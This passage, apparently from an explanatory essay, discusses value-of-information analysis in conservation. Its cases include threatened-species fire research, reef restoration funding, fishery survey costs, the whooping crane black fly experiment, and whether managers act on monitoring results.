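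Frequent fires affect 972 of the species and communities, so the total value of learning about these fires is large. Multiplying 972 by 0.148 gives a gain equivalent to moving about 144 species from certain loss to certain survival. But the species respond to fire in many different ways, and Nicol and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty about fire is notoriously hard to reduce. A single study could therefore deliver only a small part of that gain.

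The largest values may also reflect the experts' lack of knowledge more than what research would find. Suppose experts think every persistence score from 0 to 1 is equally likely, both with management and without it, and treat the two scores as independent. The average is 0.5 either way, but the better of the two scores averages 0.667, so the EVPI is 16.7 points. The figure for birds and cats is close to that. But the two scores are probably related, because a bird that is doing badly for other reasons will tend to do badly whether or not anyone controls the cats. Accounting for this would reduce the value of learning.

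Nicol and colleagues also divided the uncertainty into three parts. Learning how well an action reduces a threat was worth almost nothing, because any reduction is at least as good as none and the analysis ignored the action's cost. Learning how species respond to management and learning how they fare without it were each worth about 6 points per species. So monitoring untreated sites can be as useful as monitoring treated ones, which agrees with the finding that the most cost-effective experiment in the Box-Ironbark woodland would test the effect of no management.

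The calculation is a good guide to where experts doubt that management works, but it is less useful for deciding what to spend money on, because it only compares managing each threat with doing nothing. A department that can afford to tackle five of the 20 threats needs to compare them with one another, including their costs. How well each action reduces its threat could then matter a great deal, as cost efficiency did for the koalas.

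### Justifying research on the Great Barrier Reef

For some problems, nobody yet knows which actions are available, let alone how well they would work. The Reef Restoration and Adaptation Program aims to help Australia's Great Barrier Reef withstand climate change, using methods that nobody has tried on a large scale. In *Decision frameworks for restoration & adaptation investment*, Sivapalan and Bowen (2020) describe how they and the programme's partners argued for funding its research at the end of a feasibility phase that cost 6 million Australian dollars.

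They first tried to identify the best interventions, then to rank the research projects, and gave up on both because the inputs were too uncertain. They could still estimate whether research as a whole was worth funding. A cost–benefit analysis put the potential net benefit of intervening at up to A$4.1 billion under its main assumptions, with a one in ten chance of exceeding A$14.5 billion under the most favourable conditions. They then calculated how much the research would have to improve the chance of success to pay for itself:

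required increase in the chance of success = cost of the research / value of success.

An initial A$100 million would be worthwhile if it made a small-scale intervention 10 per cent more certain to succeed. A further A$50 million would need to add only another 1.8 per cent. The Australian government later funded the next phase.

As with the Port of Los Angeles investment, experts only have to judge whether the research is likely to pass this threshold. But the threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of what success is worth. If the percentages are percentage points, the first threshold implies that success is worth A$1 billion and the second about A$2.8 billion. If success is worth A$1 billion, the extra A$50 million would have to make it 5 points more likely to be justified. The two thresholds must therefore rest on different assumptions, and a funder should ask what they are.

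Sivapalan and Bowen also mention that the research spending would stimulate the economy even if nobody used the results. That may be true, but this benefit is not a value of information, since spending the same money on something else could have a similar effect. Because they set out to make an investment case, it is reasonable to scrutinize any benefit that does not depend on a better decision about the reef.

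### Learning what people would pay

The reef's cost–benefit analysis covered only benefits the team could express in money. Clean water, scenery and the survival of a species have no market price, so economists estimate what people would pay for them. They can ask people in a survey (a stated-preference study) or infer the value from behaviour, such as how far people travel to visit a lake (a revealed-preference study). The cheapest method is benefit transfer, which adapts estimates from earlier studies elsewhere.

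Pannell, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *The value of a value*, treat such a study like any other source of information and calculate whether it would improve a decision enough to repay its cost. They apply this approach to a project to improve water quality, using experts' judgments of how accurate each type of study would be. The net value of a study varied widely with the size of the project, how much people already knew, the study's accuracy and cost, and whether the benefits came from using the water or from simply knowing that it was clean.

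An invented case shows the effect of project size. A clean-up costs $10 million, and its benefits are equally likely to be $5 million or $17 million. Without further information, the agency should go ahead, because the expected net benefit is $1 million. If it knew the benefits in advance, it would go ahead only if they were $17 million, and the expected net benefit would rise to $3.5 million. Perfect information is therefore worth $2.5 million. If the costs and benefits were one hundredth as large, the same information would be worth $25,000. A survey of local households could easily cost more than that, because its price does not shrink with the project.

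Pannell and colleagues conclude that familiar claims about the value of these estimates may be too simple. Their results give an agency reason to commission a careful study when a project is large and its worth is doubtful, and to use existing estimates, or none, when a project is small or clearly worthwhile. They also partly answer the question Haag and colleagues raised about the Indonesian reef, since they put a value on finding out what people want.

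### Who pays and who benefits

The percentages in these cases cannot be ranked because they have different bases. The koala figure is a share of a management budget, the figure for marine reserves is a share of profit, and the figures for threats are points on a persistence scale. As with the geese, the amount of uncertainty was a poor guide to the value of removing it. The koala managers were unsure about basic biology, but one way of spending the money was clearly better than the rest. The agency with 20 parcels had too little money and several similar options for spending it, and a cheap survey could distinguish between them.

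The value also depends on whose costs and benefits the analyst counts. Suppose a better fish survey costs $300,000 a year, raises the expected value of the catch by $200,000, and saves the government $250,000 in expected support for fishers during closures. Fishers and the government together gain $150,000 after paying for the survey, but neither would buy it alone. In *The Value of Information*, an article from the University of California, Santa Barbara, Tasoff reports that Stier's team recommends sharing such costs among those with a stake in the fishery.

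In some fisheries in New Zealand, Canada and Australia, the industry pays most of the cost of monitoring, on the principle that those who profit from a stock should show that they are using it sustainably. This is fair in one respect, but it can fail when the stock is low. Tasoff describes a herring fishery on Canada's Pacific coast where the industry used to fund surveys of spring spawning. The stock fell below an important benchmark more than a decade ago and has not fully recovered. Monitoring declined after the drop, which made estimates of the stock less precise and may prolong the fishery's closures.

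In Stier's results, precise surveys are worth most when fish are scarce. A levy on the catch raises the least money then and the most when fish are plentiful, so the fishery would need to save part of the levy in good years or have a public agency guarantee the surveys in bad ones.

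## Judging whether an analysis is sound and whether it was used

An agency should check a value-of-information analysis before paying for a survey based on it. Suppose a consultant tells the wetland agency that information about the cause of the decline is worth 26 per cent. That figure is correct for a perfect answer, as a share of the 76 birds expected without one. But the survey on offer is right only 80 per cent of the time, so it is worth 15 per cent, or 9 per cent after a season's delay. The agency needs to know how the consultant calculated any of these figures before using it.

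In their 2019 review, Bolam and colleagues proposed common reporting standards for value-of-information analyses. Only 30 of the 1,225 papers they found applied the method to biodiversity conservation. Of these, 27 calculated EVPI and six calculated EVSI. Most therefore set an upper limit on the value of research without valuing a specific study. None of the papers reported whether the research would inform management.

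In the same spirit, a reader of a finished analysis should look for:

- the person or agency that will decide, and the date by which they must;
- the full list of actions, including doing nothing, and whether the decision-maker has the money and legal authority for each;
- the hypotheses, their prior weights, where the weights came from, and what happens when they vary;
- the predicted score of every action under every hypothesis;
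- the type of value (EVPI, partial EVPI or EVSI), and whether the analyst has subtracted the costs of the study and of waiting;
- the units of the score, and the baseline for any percentage;
- the time horizon and the discount rate.

The predicted scores are especially useful because a reader can use them with the weights to redo the arithmetic. The discrepancy in the woodland study's abstract shows that even published work is worth checking this way. A reader can also catch some errors without the scores. For a single decision, before costs, a study of one question cannot be worth more than that question's partial EVPI, and no partial EVPI can exceed the total EVPI.

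### Why the values are often small

Analyses of cranes, woodland and thistles found substantial gains from better information, but many others have found gains of a few per cent or less. Holden, Akinlotan and colleagues (2024), in *Why shouldn't I collect more data?*, say that these low values often contradict the intuition of ecologists and managers, and that people are less willing to use the method when they don't understand why the values are low. They found an exact solution for the smallest possible problem, which has two actions and two states (the hypotheses in the wetland table), and then simulated 10 million larger problems.

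Suppose each action is the best one in one of the two states. If the first state has probability p, g₁ is the gap between the two actions' scores in that state, and g₂ is the gap in the other state, then

EVPI = the smaller of p × g₁ and (1 − p) × g₂.

For the wetland, the two expected regrets are 24 and 20 birds. Since p and 1 − p add up to one, at least one of them is no more than a half, so the EVPI can never exceed half the larger gap. Holden and colleagues prove this limit for every problem with two actions and two states. For the wetland the limit is 25 birds, so a consultant who reported an EVPI of 30 would have made a mistake.

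The limit rises with the number of actions. Under any hypothesis, at least one action has no regret, so the average regret of m actions is at most (m − 1)/m of the largest regret in the table. The EVPI is the lowest expected regret of any action, so it cannot exceed that average. The limit is therefore two-thirds of the largest regret for three actions and six-sevenths for the seven crane strategies. This helps explain why the value of information tended to rise with the number of actions and states in the simulations.

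In half of the simulated problems with two actions and two states, information was worth nothing because one action was at least as good as the other in both states. Random scores would produce this result, since the action that is better in the first state has a 0.5 chance of being better in the second. With three states, the chance that one action is best in all of them falls to 0.25. Real scores are not random, and a cheap, reliable action may well be best in every state, so information might have zero value more often in a real table than in a simulated one.

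Positive values also tend to be small. For example, if each score is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and the two states are equally likely, the average EVPI is 0.05. The best action on present knowledge has an average expected score of 0.62, so perfect information raises that average by about 8 per cent.

A short list of actions is therefore one explanation for a low value of information. The woodland study supports it, because information became more valuable there as managers gained options. More options tend to raise the value of information but don't always do so. Adding the nesting islands to the wetland table, for example, lowered the EVPI. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, remarks that general claims about what drives the value of information have been hard to formulate or have been disproved by counterexamples.

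The islands lowered the EVPI because they are a hedge, an action that does fairly well whichever hypothesis is true. An analyst can test whether a hedge is lowering the EVPI by removing it from the options and recalculating. The best evidence that hedging matters in practice comes from the equal-weights harvest rule for the geese. For the koalas, the EVPI was low because of differences in cost efficiency instead.

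Low values can also come from hypotheses that are too narrow. Suppose the wetland manager has a tested option that yields 70 birds, and an expert thinks that floating nest rafts would yield 60, with a 90 per cent chance that the true number is between 52 and 68. If d is the ten-bird gap and the uncertainty follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

EVPI = σ × φ(d/σ) − d × Φ(−d/σ),

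where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. Here σ is about 5, and perfect information about the rafts is worth only 0.04 of a bird.

But if this expert is as overconfident as the people McKenzie and colleagues describe, the stated range has only a 50 per cent chance of containing the true value, and the 90 per cent range should run from 40 to 80 birds. The information is then worth 1.4 birds, over thirty times as much. An analyst can easily check for this effect by widening the ranges, but it is much harder to test for a hypothesis that nobody has listed.

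Finally, the calculated values may be right and people's expectations too high. *Why do we continue gathering so much superfluous information*, an article from the German business school WHU, describes an experiment in which people could make a decision using what they already knew or buy more information first. They bought too much, mainly because they overrated the quality of the information. Neither risk aversion nor curiosity explained much of this. The experiment did not involve wildlife management, so it is only indirect evidence about ecologists.

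Conservation budgets may support the same conclusion. *Half of resources in threatened species conservation plans* reports that research and monitoring receive about half of the resources in such plans, and contrasts this with the limit of 1.7 per cent from the koala study. The difference is not a fair measure of waste, because the koala figure applies to particular uncertainties about one species and the plans may fund monitoring that serves other purposes.

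### What happened to the cranes

The whooping crane study is one of the few analyses whose follow-up can be checked. It ranked the black fly hypothesis as the most valuable to test. In the springs of 2011 and 2012, the partnership that runs the reintroduction treated two rivers where the flies bred near the Necedah refuge. According to the International Crane Foundation, the treatment was Bti, a soil bacterium used as an alternative to chemical insecticides.

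Barzen, Converse and colleagues (2018), in *Examination of multiple working hypotheses to address reproductive failure*, report that the probability of hatching doubled when the flies were suppressed. They also tested two other explanations. Nests did slightly worse if the parents' ancestors had spent more generations in captivity, but the parents' nesting experience made no difference. The following spring, without treatment, the nests failed again. WPR's *Black Flies Disturbing Nesting Whooping Cranes*, a Wisconsin radio report, says that 20 pairs nested at the refuge and abandoned 17 of the nests, which had dense clouds of flies around them when researchers collected the eggs. The return of the failures makes it less likely that the treatment merely coincided with two good years for nesting.

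However, Barzen and colleagues found that hatching more chicks did not improve reproductive success, and concluded that controlling the flies would not by itself make the population grow fast enough. *The Eastern Migratory Population of Whooping Cranes* (Fasbender, Staller and colleagues, 2015), a US Fish and Wildlife Service planning document, reports that from the start of the reintroduction to June 2015, the cranes made 197 nests and hatched at least 63 chicks, of which seven survived to fledge. In population models from 2014, the cranes were declining or extinct within 75 years under every scenario.

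The experiment supports the choice of black flies as the first hypothesis to test, at least as an explanation for abandoned nests. It cannot show that the calculated value of 0.063 was right, because that value was an average over all the results a test might have produced. The experiment also tested killing the flies, which the experts had not considered the best strategy even if flies were the cause. Killing them improved hatching, but the experts had scored the strategies mainly on young fledged per pair, and they may have been right to expect little improvement on that measure.

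The original framing had no separate place for the chicks' survival after hatching. The objectives included fledging, so each expert had to allow for chick deaths within a single prediction, while the eight hypotheses concerned why nests failed. Splitting the prediction in two would have exposed the problem:

young fledged per nest = chicks hatched per nest × share of chicks that fledge.

The 2015 totals give 63/197 × 7/63 = 0.32 × 0.11 = 0.036. The experts had expected 0.185 young per pair each year from the preferred strategy, about five times as many. The comparison is rough, because some pairs nest more than once a year and the experts were predicting results after the strategy was fully in place. But if they overestimated fledging by a similar factor for every strategy, the apparent gain from perfect information over ten years falls from seven cranes to one or two.

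Leaving out a hypothesis can make an analysis overvalue some information and undervalue other information. The analysis probably overstated what the refuge would gain from explaining the nest failures, and it put no value on finding out why chicks died. The partnership's later work treated nest survival and chick survival separately. According to Journey North, a wildlife education programme, the most valuable hypotheses were then black flies, genetics and rearing by costumed humans for nest survival, and predation, inexperience and genetics for chick survival.

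The case also shows why a reader should check that each action is available. Fasbender and colleagues did not support treating the rivers every year, partly because regional policy barred the use of Bti on the Service's land and partly because of possible side effects. Other species may depend on the flies, so the decision had objectives that the crane workshop had set aside. In *The dilemma of pest suppression in the conservation of endangered species*, Adler, Barzen and colleagues (2018) recommend a decision analysis that weighs these trade-offs openly and looks for new alternatives.

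Managers used the result in other ways. The recovery team advised against further releases at Necedah until it better understood the failures, and releases moved to areas with fewer flies. The Service also planned to remove eggs from early nests so that pairs would nest again after the worst of the fly season. This plan was not among the seven strategies in the original table. The experts had thought that if flies were to blame, it would be best to leave the eggs in the nests, which is nearly the opposite.

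The population still depends on captive-bred birds. The International Crane Foundation's *From Egg to Fledge* (July 2025) reports that nest success has improved, but that only about 18 per cent of wild-hatched chicks fledged between 2006 and 2023. Chicks without a sibling and those with experienced parents were more likely to survive. Managers already take one egg from each two-egg nest to supply the captive flock, and this may therefore help the remaining chick.

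*How monitoring matters for nature conservation*, by Helmstedt, Holden and colleagues, describes the same difficulty in a programme for the malleefowl, a threatened Australian bird. The programme tested whether controlling invasive species would help the malleefowl. The control reduced the invasive species but did little for the bird. In both cases the action had its intended first effect but little of the expected benefit followed, so an analyst should ask experts about each step between action and benefit separately.

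### When nobody acts on the answer

The crane managers did respond to their experiment, as the usual calculation assumes managers will. If an agency instead has a probability u of acting on a survey's result and otherwise keeps its original plan, the survey is worth u × EVSI. The 80 per cent survey of the wetland has an EVSI of 11.2 birds, or $11,200 at $1,000 a bird. If it costs $6,000, the agency should buy it only if u is above 0.54. An agency that accepts a result only when it supports the existing plan gains nothing from the survey, because the plan never changes.

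Since Bolam and colleagues' review, studies of uptake have mostly looked at scientific evidence in general, and they suggest that u is often well below one. *Bridging research and practice in conservation* reviewed 19 survey or interview studies, mostly of resource managers, and concluded that evidence is rarely the first, most used or most valued source in conservation decisions. Sabo et al. (2024) found that practitioners lack the time, money and staff to put new tools and techniques into practice.

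Foster, Canchola and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the science and data foundation for Federal public lands decisions*, examined the citations in 70 environmental assessments that the US Bureau of Land Management completed in Colorado from 2015 to 2019. Each assessment has sections on the resources that a proposed action might affect, such as rare plants. Only 24 per cent of these sections cited any science, and 21 per cent cited any data. Assessments of oil and gas projects averaged 41 citations, and those of recreation projects averaged six. Citations are an imperfect measure of use, since a manager may know the research without citing it or cite a paper that made no difference.

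The Applied Ecologist's *Conservation is becoming more evidence-based* (2026) describes a search of about 162,000 conservation and environmental job adverts from 2002 to 2025 for terms linked to evidence-based practice. The researchers tentatively conclude that awareness of such practice is spreading, and possibly its use, but that the practice is far from routine. Job adverts show what employers say they want, which may differ from what new employees have time to do.

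*Value of Information* (2022), a review of behavioural and social factors, raises the deeper objection that people under pressure often adapt the first workable plan they think of instead of comparing alternatives, and interpret information in the light of their beliefs and loyalties. The review questions whether a single figure can capture the worth of information that different people will use for different purposes. This is a good reason to distrust any figure presented as a dataset's value to everyone. It matters less when an analysis names one decision-maker and one choice, although the analyst should still ask how that person usually decides. If a manager has already made up their mind, the money for a survey is better spent on conserving the birds.

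### Monitoring that serves other purposes

Monitoring may be useful even if it would not change any manager's plan. Helmstedt and colleagues list 15 reasons to monitor and argue that attempts to quantify its benefits usually consider only a few of them. Besides guiding management, monitoring can help verify that landowners have done what they were paid to do, build a case for a new law, attract funding, train volunteers, or answer the public's questions about species they care about. In northern Australia, years of joint monitoring by academics and Indigenous rangers showed how far mammals had declined, which helped win local support for controlling cats.

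Decision analysts can reply that information still has to change a decision. In a commentary on the paper, Rhett Ayers Butler, the founder of the environmental news site Mongabay, concludes that a programme may not be worth its cost if nobody can explain which specific decision the data would change and how. Helmstedt and colleagues themselves think monitoring always needs an explicit reason. They also say that, where studies have measured it, money spent on monitoring has rarely achieved more for conservation than the same money spent on management.

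The reply works well for some of the 15 reasons because they involve a decision, even though somebody else makes it. Monitoring showed large declines in Australia's southern greater glider, a tree-dwelling marsupial, but the government took six years to change its status from vulnerable to endangered. An analyst could treat the government as the decision-maker and estimate how much sooner it would have acted with better data. That estimate would be little more than a guess, because Helmstedt and colleagues found hardly any evidence on how much information it takes to change a policy.

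Audits are harder to fit into the standard calculation. Suppose an agency pays each landowner $5,000 to plant trees, and a landowner who skips the planting saves $1,000. If the agency inspects one property in ten and takes back the payment from anyone who cheated, cheating costs an average of $500 and is still profitable. Inspecting more than one in five makes it unprofitable. The inspectors may then find trees on every property, so their reports never change what the agency does. Without the inspections, though, some landowners would not have planted. A value-of-information analysis that took the landowners' behaviour as given would value these inspections at zero, so the analyst has to include how the prospect of inspection changes that behaviour.

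Benefits unrelated to decisions, such as volunteers' health and enjoyment, belong among the objectives. The wetland agency could reasonably keep a bird count that never affects its plans if the volunteers gain enough from it. It should also consider whether they would enjoy planting reeds as much, since the reeds would help the birds directly.

Basic research and general observation are the strongest cases against relying on the calculation alone. Routine measurements of the atmosphere revealed the ozone hole, which nobody was looking for. Rachel Carson used birdwatchers' notes in linking the pesticide DDT to declining bird numbers. A calculation based on hypotheses listed beforehand would have undervalued these observations. But they are famous successes, and a fair estimate of the value of such work would also have to include the long-running programmes that found nothing useful. Helmstedt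 and colleagues call the right level of investment in basic research "essentially unknowable".

Agencies therefore have to use judgement to set aside some money for such work, much as they do for other things they cannot price. With 15 acceptable reasons for monitoring, defenders of almost any programme can find one to justify it afterwards. Helmstedt and colleagues offer a checklist for recording, before monitoring begins, each reason, how close it is to the final outcome and how strong the evidence for it is. An agency could also record what the programme must achieve, and by what date, to keep its funding.
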